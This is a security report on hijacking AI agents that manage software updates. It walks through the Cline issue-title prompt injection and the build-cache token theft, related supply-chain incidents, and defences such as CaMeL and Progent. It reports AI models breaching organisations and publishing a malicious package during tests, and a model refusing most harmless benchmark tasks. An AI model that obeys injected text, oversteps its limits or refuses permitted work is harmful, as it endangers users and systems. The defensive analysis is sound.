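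On paper, the agent had few rights. Its GitHub credential let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code or publish a release. The only other secret within its direct reach was the key that paid for its use of Claude. The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, described how an attacker could get from there to Cline's publishing tokens:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a helper program. The job copies the title straight into Claude's instructions, Claude installs the program, and the attacker's code runs.
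2. That code replaces files in the project's build cache, where GitHub stores downloaded components so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. The agent's job shared this cache with other jobs in the project.
3. Another job, which publishes a test version of Cline every night, loads the replaced files and runs them.
4. The nightly job holds publishing tokens, so the attacker's code can copy them.

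The tokens used to publish Cline's nightly releases could also publish its ordinary ones. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which carry Cline's extension for code editors, tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single product. On npm, where Cline publishes its command-line version, the nightly and ordinary releases belonged to the same package.

The nightly job trusted whatever was in the cache because only the project's own jobs could write there. That was reasonable until one of those jobs began following instructions from people outside the project. A list of the agent's permissions would not have revealed the problem, because the agent had no permission to publish but could write files that a more powerful job would later run.

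The example organisation could make the same mistake. Its patch-management agent downloads packages to a test machine. If that machine shares a folder with the system that prepares packages for deployment, someone who hijacks the agent could alter those packages without using the agent's management-server key.

### Five weeks of unanswered reports

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer a week later, sent the chief executive a direct message on 18 January and emailed the company's security address again on 7 February. The only reply he got was an automatic ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes.

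Cline also began replacing its publishing tokens. According to Rizwan, it replaced the two for the extension stores but deleted the wrong npm token. Staff then checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens even though the exposed one was still active.

On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX. He forwarded it to Cline, which replied the next day that it had cancelled all the old tokens and found no unauthorised releases. On 17 February, at 11:26 UTC, someone used an npm token that was still active to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline published a clean version at 19:23 UTC and revoked the correct token.

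StepSecurity, a company that monitors software packages, flagged Cline's 2.3.0 release after 14 minutes. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that an automated workflow had published earlier releases through trusted publishing, with provenance records. An ordinary user account published version 2.3.0 without one, so an installer that required provenance would have rejected it.

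Trusted publishing didn't protect Cline because npm still accepted the old token. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs advises publishers to disable uploads with traditional tokens when they adopt trusted publishing (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). StepSecurity detected the release quickly, but it remained the current version for more than seven and a half hours after the alert.

### What Khan demonstrated and what the attacker did

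Khan reproduced only the first step of the attack. He copied Cline's repository, used his own key for Claude and changed the job only to record more detail. Claude Opus 4.5 ran his code in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. He worked out the remaining steps from the project's public configuration and his earlier research on build caches, without testing them on Cline's systems. Rizwan describes the same route and doesn't dispute that it would have worked.

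The attacker used a valid npm token to publish version 2.3.0. It is less clear how they got the token, but there are two pieces of evidence that it came through the agent.

The first is a series of failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February. Khan recognised a pattern that his own open-source tool for cache attacks can leave behind. He concluded that someone had apparently poisoned the cache and that the issue-sorting agent was the most obvious way in, but he couldn't confirm that an attacker had used it.

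The second is a deleted issue that Bargury recovered from a public archive of GitHub activity (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026). On 28 January, an account whose name imitated GitHub's automation opened an issue on the real Cline repository. The title contained an instruction for the agent to install a helper program from the attacker's copy of the code. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

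The title closely resembled those in Khan's tests. Khan confirmed to Bargury that his test repository had been public until recently, so the attacker may have learned the method there, 12 days before Khan published it. A researcher who publicly tests an attack on an agent can reveal it to others long before the vendor fixes anything.

Bargury, who investigated with an AI tool, is highly confident that the person behind this account stole the tokens and published the release. This is plausible, since the suspicious failures in the nightly jobs began three days after the issue appeared. But he couldn't recover the program that the issue would have made Claude install, and he gives no direct record of the token being copied. The person who published the release could also have got the token from whoever stole it. The evidence is even weaker for his suggestion that the attacker was a bug hunter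 giving a demonstration, which he bases on the account's other activity and the harmless release.

### Why the Cline release did little harm

The attacker's only changes to the package were a new version number and a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline's main program was unchanged from the previous release. Likhith reports about 4,000 downloads of the package. The number of affected machines could be lower, because one machine can download a package repeatedly and some systems download packages only to copy or scan them.

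Rizwan says that the release contained no malicious code and that nobody took users' data. Likhith takes a more serious view because OpenClaw can run commands, read files and stay active in the background after a restart. Plate, in The Hacker News, rates the overall impact as low because the script didn't install or start OpenClaw's background service. Plate's assessment fits the evidence better, since an unwanted program that isn't running is a nuisance, though an organisation would still want to remove it.

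However, the harm was low because of what the attacker chose to install. The same script could have run malware with the user's rights. An attack through Cline's editor extension could have reached many more people, because Cline had reported 5 million installations and editors can update extensions automatically. The tokens for that extension had been exposed to the same attack until 9 February. Cline audited every release of the extension from the exposure period and found no unauthorised ones.

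Cline has since removed its issue-sorting agents and says any replacement will have read-only access and no shell. Its publishing jobs no longer use the shared cache, and it has stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Staff who replace a credential must now test that the old one no longer works.

### A compromised toolkit for building agents

On 17 November 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework to the Python registry PyPI. Developers use this open-source toolkit to build AI agents and can install it from PyPI under the name agent-framework. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) gives the upload times as 20:35 and 21:08 UTC.

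PyPI quarantined the attacker's first version of Microsoft's Agent Framework package after 31 minutes, and a second appeared two minutes later and lasted about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026). PyPI responded quickly, but quarantining the first file didn't stop the attacker from uploading another.

The malware ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program used the toolkit. The toolkit still worked normally, so its users had little reason to notice. The malware collected passwords and keys from files, settings and up to 300 other running programs, and sent them to the attacker.

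The malware also tried to obtain credentials that weren't stored on the machine. A program running in Microsoft's Azure cloud can often request a short-lived token without a password. This is normally safer than storing a password, but malware on the same machine can make the same request. The malware requested such tokens from Azure, and its second version also requested them from GitHub's build service. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports StepSecurity's caution that nobody has confirmed either service issued any.

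Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system that can request new tokens "is itself a credential". Replacing the stolen passwords therefore isn't enough if the attacker can still make requests from that system. A patch-management agent with short-lived credentials would have the same weakness. A stolen token would soon expire, but malware on the agent's machine could keep requesting new ones.

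Few machines are likely to have installed the malicious versions. The package normally has nearly 200,000 downloads a month, and TechRadar used its average rate of 287 an hour to estimate about 150 downloads of the malicious versions. The same rate over the full 39 minutes they were available would give about 187. The actual rate that evening could have been higher or lower.

Read provides better evidence of how much the attacker received. The malware sent its data to a free public web service, which had captured at most 50 submissions. The number of victims may differ, because one machine could send several submissions and a firewall could block others. A single submission could contain working keys to an organisation's cloud systems.

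Nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker gained access. Read found no matching release in the project's repository and noticed that the first malicious version lacked files that normally accompany a release, so someone may have built it elsewhere and uploaded it directly. *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026), Microsoft's statement of 25 November, confirms that the malicious code was never in the repository but doesn't explain how it reached PyPI. Microsoft still had the repository closed at that point. There is no public evidence that anyone hijacked an AI agent to carry out this attack.

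The incident matters for patch management because automatic updates were one way to receive the malware. Taylor tells developers to check whether they merged an automated update to either version. If the example organisation had built its agent with this toolkit and updated it during those 39 minutes, the malware could have stolen the key to the management server. PyPI removed the files, but this didn't delete copies that organisations had already downloaded to their internal repositories, where an agent might still find them.

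The malware that Read describes stole credentials but didn't publish anything itself. Package worms also use stolen publishing credentials to release infected versions of the victim's own packages, which then infect the machines of people who install them. Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma were two waves of such attacks in 2026. If a patch-management agent installs an infected package on a machine that holds publishing credentials, it helps the worm spread by doing its normal job, so the worm doesn't need to mislead a language model. The organisation's internal repository would be an especially useful target, because the organisation's endpoints already trust it.

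### Management systems abused without AI

Attackers who control a management server can reach many machines without an AI agent. The best-known example is the attack on customers of Kaseya, an American software company whose VSA product lets IT service companies manage their clients' computers. On 2 July 2021, criminals exploited flaws in VSA servers that customers ran themselves. They used those servers to send the managed computers ransomware disguised as a fix for the VSA program installed there. Ransomware encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment.

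Kaseya said that the attack had compromised fewer than 60 of its direct customers but up to 1,500 businesses further down the supply chain, or about 25 for each compromised customer. The attackers claimed to have infected more than a million machines, but nobody confirmed that number. In many cases, encryption took hours at most, and Kaseya told customers to shut down their servers the same day. The Kaseya attackers misused software that was already installed, whereas the SolarWinds intruders had altered the publisher's software before it reached customers.

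#### TrueConf: an update that nobody checked

Check Point Research's *Operation TrueChaos* (2026) describes an attack in early 2026 that used a video-conferencing server to distribute malware to government offices in Southeast Asia. TrueConf, which makes the software, lets organisations run their own server, and the program on each computer checks that server for updates. A government IT department ran the server in this case for dozens of government entities. The attackers gained control of it and replaced the update file, and the server supplied the same malicious update to all of those entities.

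The program on each computer accepted the update because it came from the organisation's own server. It didn't check who had made the update or whether anyone had changed it. A proper signature check would have stopped this attack, provided the signing key wasn't also on the server.

Users still had to accept the update. Check Point Research thinks the attackers probably sent them a link that opened TrueConf, which then offered the new version. The malicious file upgraded the program as well as installing the malware, so a user who checked afterwards would have seen the version number they expected. The investigators didn't recover the final piece of malware, but they identified it with high confidence as Havoc, a program that lets an outsider control a computer.

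Check Point Research doesn't say how the attackers took over the server, how many computers installed the update or how long the operation lasted. The best available measure of the operation's reach is therefore that one server supplied dozens of entities. TrueConf fixed the missing check in version 8.5.3, released in March 2026. NIST, which runs the US vulnerability database, notes that the flaw is in the government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

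#### Stryker: a mass wipe without malware

On 11 March 2026, attackers used Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, to erase data from thousands of devices at Stryker, an American medical technology company, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They didn't need a malicious update, because Intune has a wipe command that IT departments use for legitimate purposes, such as clearing a lost laptop. In *Customer Updates* (2026), Stryker confirmed a cyberattack on its Microsoft systems and said it had found no sign of ransomware or other malware.

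A week later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) responded to the attack on Stryker by urging American organisations to secure their device-management systems. According to the trade magazine 24x7, both Stryker and Microsoft contributed to the alert, which makes the link between the attack and device management more credible than press reports alone would.

The number of devices wiped is less certain. A BleepingComputer report, which Fixed Intel reposted, cites an unnamed source who said the attackers wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC. The attackers claimed more than 200,000. The same source said the attackers had compromised an administrator's account and used it to create another account with control of the whole directory. SOCRadar, a security company, points out that Stryker hasn't publicly confirmed the full sequence of events.

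If the unnamed source is right, the attacker wiped about 440 devices a minute. At that rate, the example organisation would lose all 10,000 endpoints in about 23 minutes. Some employees who had enrolled their own devices in the company's network also lost personal data. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attack disrupted Stryker's manufacturing, ordering and shipping, and materially affected its first-quarter earnings.

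A signature check couldn't have helped Stryker because there was no file to verify, only a command from an account authorized to issue it. If a hijacked patch-management agent's key allows it to wipe devices as well as install updates, an attacker can cause enormous damage without malware.

### Test agents that nobody hijacked

AI agents have also attacked real systems without being hijacked. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during another cybersecurity test, according to the research organisation METR, which investigated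 their behaviour.

Both cases show that keeping hostile text away from an agent can't prevent every harmful action. Limits on what the agent can publish, install or connect to would apply whether or not someone had hijacked it. The agents in both cases were being tested on their ability to attack computer systems, so the cases don't show how often an ordinary patch-management agent would do something similar.

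### How close each incident comes

The table leaves out the test agents and the package worms. "Release rights" means the right to publish an update or send one to other machines.

| Incident | Did someone hijack an AI agent? | Did the agent hold release rights? | Did an update spread? | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, February 2026 | Probably, though nobody has proved that the token came from this attack | No, but it could write files that a publishing job ran | Yes, with about 4,000 downloads in eight hours | Cline published a clean version and revoked the token |
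| Microsoft's agent-framework, November 2026 | No public evidence of it | No agent known to be involved | Yes, with perhaps 150 to 190 downloads in 39 minutes | PyPI quarantined both versions |
| Kaseya, July 2021 | No | No agent involved; the management servers could install software | Yes, to up to 1,500 businesses within hours | Kaseya had customers shut down their servers, and later fixed the flaws |
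| TrueConf, early 2026 | No | No agent involved; the server supplied updates | Yes, from one server to dozens of government entities; duration unknown | TrueConf fixed the missing check, but nobody has reported what ended the operation |
| Stryker, March 2026 | No | No agent involved; an administrator's account could wipe devices | No, the attackers sent a wipe command to thousands of devices, in three hours according to one unnamed source | Stryker said it had contained the attack, but hasn't explained how |

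## How can the agent's authority be limited before anything goes wrong?

Nobody has found a reliable way to stop language models from following hostile text, so a safer design assumes that someone will eventually hijack the agent. Ordinary software outside the model decides what the agent may do, using fixed rules that the wording of a ticket can't change. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) says that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

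Many organisations put their rules only in the model's instructions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites research on instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the surrounding software. A hijacked model can ignore such rules.

### Splitting the agent into four parts

In the basic version of the example organisation, the same model reads employees' tickets and uses a key that covers all 10,000 endpoints. A redesign could divide the work among four components. This design is an untested illustration that combines published ideas.

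1. The reader is a language model that reads advisories, tickets, logs and release notes. It has no credentials and no tools. It can only fill in a form with a product from the organisation's list, version numbers, a severity score and a few yes-or-no answers, such as whether the update needs a restart. An ordinary program checks the form and discards anything that doesn't fit.
2. The planner is a second language model. It receives the form, the inventory and the staff's instructions, but never the original text. It can only submit a request that names an update, a version and a machine group, such as version 4 of the PDF reader for the finance laptops. The request has no field for a web address, a script or a file.
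3. The policy service contains no language model. It compares each request with a catalogue of signed updates that staff have accepted, and checks whether this group may receive this version at this time. Staff sign the catalogue with keys that no agent can use.
4. The installer on each endpoint receives the order through the management server, checks the file's signature and hash again, and runs it.

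The management server must accept commands only from the policy service, so the organisation has to revoke the agent's old key and test that it no longer works, which Cline failed to do with its npm token. The organisation must also treat the inventory and the installation results like tickets, because programs on the endpoints can put text in them.

Suppose the catalogue lists 300 products with two permitted versions each, and staff have defined 20 machine groups. The planner can then make 300 × 2 × 20 = 12,000 requests, each of which would install something staff had already accepted. The basic agent, by contrast, could name any package in any repository.

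The redesigned agent can do less. An advisory may tell administrators to export a database before updating, and a form with no field for that instruction would leave it out. Staff would have to handle such updates themselves. The agent also can't deploy its own script for a flaw that has no patch, because a new script isn't in the catalogue until staff review and sign it.

### One hostile ticket in the new design

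Suppose an attacker submits a ticket claiming that version 4 of the PDF reader crashes and that the IT department has approved version 3 from a particular website as the fix. Version 3 has a security hole that version 4 closed, and the website belongs to the attacker.

The reader treats the ticket as genuine. It fills in the form with the product, the problem and the suggested version, but the form has no field for the website address, so the planner never receives it. Working from this false report, the planner requests version 3 for the finance laptops.

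Version 3 has a valid signature from the publisher, so the policy service refuses the request only if staff set version 4 as the minimum when the security fix came out. If they forgot, or kept version 3 available in case version 4 caused trouble, the request passes and the installers run a genuine but vulnerable program. The attacker, who wanted to run code on 10,000 machines, has instead reopened an old flaw on one group and still needs a way to exploit it.

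An attacker can also try to prevent an update. If hostile text causes the reader to record a serious flaw as minor, the planner may never request the fix, and the policy service can't correct this by refusing requests. The organisation could address this by having a fixed program schedule every update in the catalogue for installation by a deadline, unless a person postpones it. The agent could bring an update forward but not delay it past the deadline.

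The redesign deals with other attacks to varying degrees:

| What the attacker tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Installing a package from an outside repository | Blocked, because the catalogue doesn't list it |
| Sending a script or wiping devices | Blocked, provided the policy service's own account also lacks these rights |
| Installing a genuine update on the wrong machines or at a harmful time | Partly blocked, depending on how precisely staff have defined groups and hours |
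| Requesting the same restart repeatedly to disrupt work | Succeeds unless the policy service limits repeated orders |
| Hiding malicious code in a release that the publisher signs, as in the SolarWinds attack | Succeeds if staff accept the release into the catalogue |

### Design patterns that separate text from action

The reader and planner follow two of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The reader works like the first half of map-reduce, and the planner is an action selector.

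| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and doesn't see their results | Which listed action it picks, if the request itself is hostile |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | The values in those calls, such as the body of an email |
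| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools examines each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools without seeing untrusted text, while another reads the text without tools | The values that the reading model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | The values that the program passes to tools |
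| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The first action, which the model chose while it could still see the request |

All six patterns work by making the agent less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They present ten case studies, including a file-management assistant and a software-writing agent, to show that narrower agents can still be useful. The patterns depend on ordinary code enforcing the separation correctly. How often attacks succeed and how many fewer tasks the agent completes both depend on the agent a developer builds with the patterns, so there is no single figure for either.

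Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker check. The rule applies until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, according to the wording in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until then, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
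- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as through human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

The basic patch-management agent has all three properties. In the redesign, the reader processes untrustworthy inputs but has no access to the management server and can't change anything. The planner can request changes to sensitive systems but doesn't read the original text.

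The rule is meant to prevent the worst consequences of prompt injection, but it can't guarantee that an agent is harmless. An agent with access to sensitive systems and the power to change them can still do damage by mistake, even though the diagram that Conffab reproduces labels any combination of two properties "Safe". The rule also doesn't include estimates of how often attacks would succeed or how much less useful the agent would be at its task, since these depend on which property the designer removes and how.

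Splitting an agent into two sessions can technically satisfy the rule without making the agent safe. If the reading session sends the planning session a free-text summary, that summary can pass on the attacker's instructions. Tests of a system called CaMeL have shown this problem.

### CaMeL: keeping data out of the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses two models and an interpreter. A privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a Python program to carry out the task. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes untrusted text when the program calls for it. The interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the organisation's policies on which values may go where, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains.

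Suppose an administrator asks a CaMeL agent to fix a flaw on the finance laptops. The privileged model might write a program that fetches the advisory, has the quarantined model extract the version number, and orders that version. A hostile advisory can't add a step that deletes logs, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the advisory.

This guarantee is called control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as keeping the agent's tool calls within a plan determined only by trusted information. The guarantee depends on the user's request and the tool descriptions being trustworthy. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the plan the program takes and change the values passed to a tool call.

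This gap is serious for patch management because a harmful order and a legitimate one use the same installation tool and may differ only in the version number. CaMeL's control-flow guarantee would therefore not stop the downgrade to version 3 of the PDF reader. The organisation would also need a policy that rejects old versions or limits which sources can supply a version number.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether CaMeL still works when one agent delegates tasks to others. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 agent tasks such as handling email and bank payments, by dividing each task's tools among several agents. They ran 949 attack cases for each model and arrangement.

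| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In each of the few attacks that got past CaMeL, one agent copied untrusted text into its written instructions to another, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". In a separate demonstration with GPT-5.2, hostile text in a database made a notification agent email job applicants' details to an outside address, even though CaMeL protected every agent involved.

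The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of data values. The receiving agent's privileged model can read the instruction but not the values. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The fixed-field form between the reader and the planner serves a similar purpose in the redesigned patch-management agent.

GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable, even though it scored zero without any defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak, and point to tests in which adaptive attacks had some success against every frontier model evaluated. Claude Fable 5's results are also hard to interpret. It refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because they resembled a security test.

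Agents complete substantially fewer tasks with CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on 112 multi-step professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the strongest two. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports a better result on the original AgentDojo, where CaMeL blocked nearly all attacks with "comparable task performance".

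One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it. This may be less of a problem in patch management than in varied office work, because the inputs and steps are more predictable, but the benchmarks don't test that. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without security policies, so their results don't show how well rules about versions or machine groups would work, or how many legitimate updates such rules would block.

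### Progent: rules for each tool call

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) can be added to an existing agent with fewer changes, because it checks the agent's tool calls without controlling how the agent plans. Its policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to a named tool with particular values. One rule could allow the installation tool to install only version 4 of the PDF reader, and only on the finance laptops. Progent checks the rules that forbid calls first, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

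A language model writes the policy for each task from the user's request, before the agent reads any untrusted data. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more about the task, but hostile text could influence these proposals. Progent therefore compares the new policy with the old one using a solver, a program that can settle certain logical questions exactly. The new policy takes effect automatically only if every tool call it allows was already allowed by the old one. Removing a machine group would pass this check, but adding one would require approval.

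The guarantee that the agent's permissions can't grow without approval depends on an honest request from the user, a suitable first policy and an approver who refuses harmful changes.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly with GPT-4o. It cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. They report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. However, in these tests Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore show how well the language model wrote the rules, but provide little evidence about the solver's guarantee.

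On AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the first policy was left unchanged throughout the task, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, so the reviewer had relatively little to do. Even a 1.0% success rate would be too high for an unsupervised patch-management agent, because an attacker can make many attempts.

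*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that hostile tool results could cause Progent to relax its restrictions. The solver prevents the relaxation only if someone refuses the change, and it can't correct a policy that was too broad from the start.

Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task requires, such as persuading an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. Persuading a patch-management agent to choose a signed but vulnerable version is the same kind of attack if the policy allows that version.

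An IT department could avoid some of these problems by writing most of the rules itself. Its catalogue, machine groups and maintenance hours change slowly, so it doesn't need a model to write a new policy for each ticket. Progent supports fixed policies, and the rules for an individual task can't permit anything the fixed policies forbid.

Several other systems combine models with fixed rules in similar ways. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes four:

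- FIDES labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and carries those labels through to later tool calls.
- RTBAS uses models to work out which earlier information a tool call depends on. It stopped every targeted attack on AgentDojo with a small loss in completed tasks.
- MetaPermit and IntentCap have a model extract structured facts, and then let fixed rules allow or refuse the action.

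Hostile text can still mislead a model that extracts facts or judges dependencies. A patch-management system that used such a model would therefore have the same weakness as the redesigned agent's reader, which can fill in a valid form with false information.

### Credentials that fit one task

A policy service can't limit an agent that has a key to bypass it. Each agent therefore needs its own identity and only the credentials its job requires. *Agyn* (2026) describes an open-source platform that gives each agent a separate certificate when the agent starts, so other services can identify which agent is calling. The platform keeps passwords and keys out of the container that runs the agent and gives them only to the components that need them.

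*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, where an audit had found 12 keys in one agent's settings file. In this design, the agent sends its requests to a proxy, a separate program that adds the key and forwards them. Someone who hijacks the agent can't copy the key but can still send requests through the proxy. The proxy therefore limits where requests can go, how large they can be and how often the agent can send them.

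Maiti's design also runs each agent in a sandbox and blocks network connections to unapproved destinations. In the example organisation, a network rule could prevent the reader from contacting the management server. The sandbox adds about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, which is negligible compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model takes to respond.

An agent with its own identity can still send requests it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder may take. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) notes that a hijacked agent may act outside its task even when it is correctly authenticated.

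The organisation can reduce this risk by issuing a token for each task. When the policy service accepts a request, it could issue a token that covers installing version 4 of the PDF reader on 200 finance laptops and expires after two hours. It would send the token straight to the management server, so the planner would never have it. The server would also count the installations so that nobody could reuse the token for a second batch. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes a system called SAGA, whose tokens have both an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.

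A short token lifetime doesn't provide this protection by itself, because an intruder who still controls the agent's machine can keep requesting new tokens, as the malware in Microsoft's Agent Framework tried to do. With 15-minute tokens, 288 requests would give the intruder three days of continuous access.

If each token is tied to an accepted request, such an intruder can ask for more tokens, but the policy service will issue them only for updates and machine groups that the rules permit. Staff also need a way to stop the service from issuing tokens when they suspect an intrusion. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) notes that confirming an agent's identity doesn't show that a valid credential is still safe to use after a compromise elsewhere in the system.

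The agent must also be unable to change the rules that restrict it. Denying it an administrator role isn't enough if it can install software on the machines that run the policy service, store the catalogue or hold the staff's signing keys. A malicious update could take over those machines and remove the restrictions. The organisation should leave these machines out of the 10,000 endpoints that the agent manages and have staff patch them separately.

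### Protecting the policy service

Moving decisions out of the agent makes the policy service an attractive target. Laws and colleagues studied this problem in SAGA, which uses a central service to register agents and enforce rules on which ones may communicate. They showed that an attacker who controls parts of this service can ignore the access rules, extract private data or block legitimate agents.

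Keeping several ordinary copies of the service helps if one crashes, but doesn't protect against a copy that gives false answers. Laws and colleagues built a version in which enough copies have to agree on each operation to outvote dishonest ones. This gave the strongest protection, but the service could handle only about 1% as many requests of the most common type. Monitoring the service's logs kept about 95% of the original capacity, and sending test requests to check its answers kept about 85%. These two methods detect most kinds of attack but don't prevent them.

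The loss of capacity may matter less for patch management, because an organisation with 10,000 endpoints might order a few hundred group updates a day, whereas SAGA has to handle frequent communication between agents. That organisation could require several copies to agree before updating its most important servers and use monitoring for the rest. Laws and colleagues propose a similar mixture, with stronger protection for more privileged agents.

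### What the six agencies and NIST recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend many of these measures. They say each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and systems should refuse any agent missing from a trusted register. Agents should receive credentials for high-impact actions only when they need them, and temporary credentials should expire when the job ends. A central policy service should check every request. The agencies also suggest separating the roles of "Reader", "Orchestrator" and "Actuator", which roughly match the reader, planner and installer in the redesign.

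The guidance is less specific about how these parts should work together. It doesn't specify what information a Reader may pass to an Orchestrator, although hostile text can reach the Orchestrator this way. It recommends the minimum privileges for each task without defining that minimum for an update agent. It also recommends signed commands but doesn't identify who should hold the signing key.

The agencies also recommend that agents provide fresh cryptographic proof of identity before each privileged action and prove that they are running unmodified code. These checks wouldn't stop a prompt injection, because hostile text changes what the model does without changing the agent's identity or code.

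The agencies also advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Installing software with administrator rights on 10,000 machines is hard to describe as either, so an organisation that followed this advice literally would probably let its agent recommend or prepare updates but not install them. The guidance doesn't address whether restrictions like those in the redesign would make installation low-risk enough.

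NIST, the US standards institute, has published general security principles that apply to agents. Under its zero-trust guidance, SP 800-207, systems should check who is making a request and what access they may have, rather than trust the request merely because it comes from inside the organisation's network. SP 800-207A extends this approach to cloud software, including the identities of programs that call each other. *Attestation is All You Need* describes these principles as necessary but insufficient for agents, because applying them doesn't by itself reveal when someone has hijacked a properly identified agent.

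In February 2026, NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which names agent identity, authorisation and security as priorities. Maiti reported the following month that the initiative had not yet published implementation guidance.

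## How can the spread of a malicious update be slowed, noticed and reversed?

Even the redesigned agent can install a malicious update if a publisher signs it and staff accept it into the catalogue. The damage then depends largely on how many machines install it before someone notices. Organisations can limit that number with a staged rollout, which installs an update on one group of machines at a time. Each group, called a ring, is larger than the last, and there is a check between rings.

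### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The clearest example of an update spreading without rings was accidental. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration file for the Windows version of its Falcon sensor, a program that watches for attacks on customers' machines. Machines that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That is an average of about 109,000 devices for each minute the file was available.

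The file had passed CrowdStrike's checks. It was written to use 21 values from the sensor, but the sensor supplied only 20. Four earlier updates of this kind had worked because they accepted anything as the 21st value, so the sensor never tried to read it. The new file required a specific value, which made the sensor read past the end of its list and crash Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the automated tests had also accepted anything as the 21st value, and that the validation program checked new files as if the sensor supplied all 21.

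CrowdStrike already released new versions of its sensor software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to the configuration files, so a customer running an older sensor could still receive the faulty file if that sensor was version 7.11 or later. The example organisation would have the same gap if it sent software through rings but let its agent change settings on every endpoint at once.

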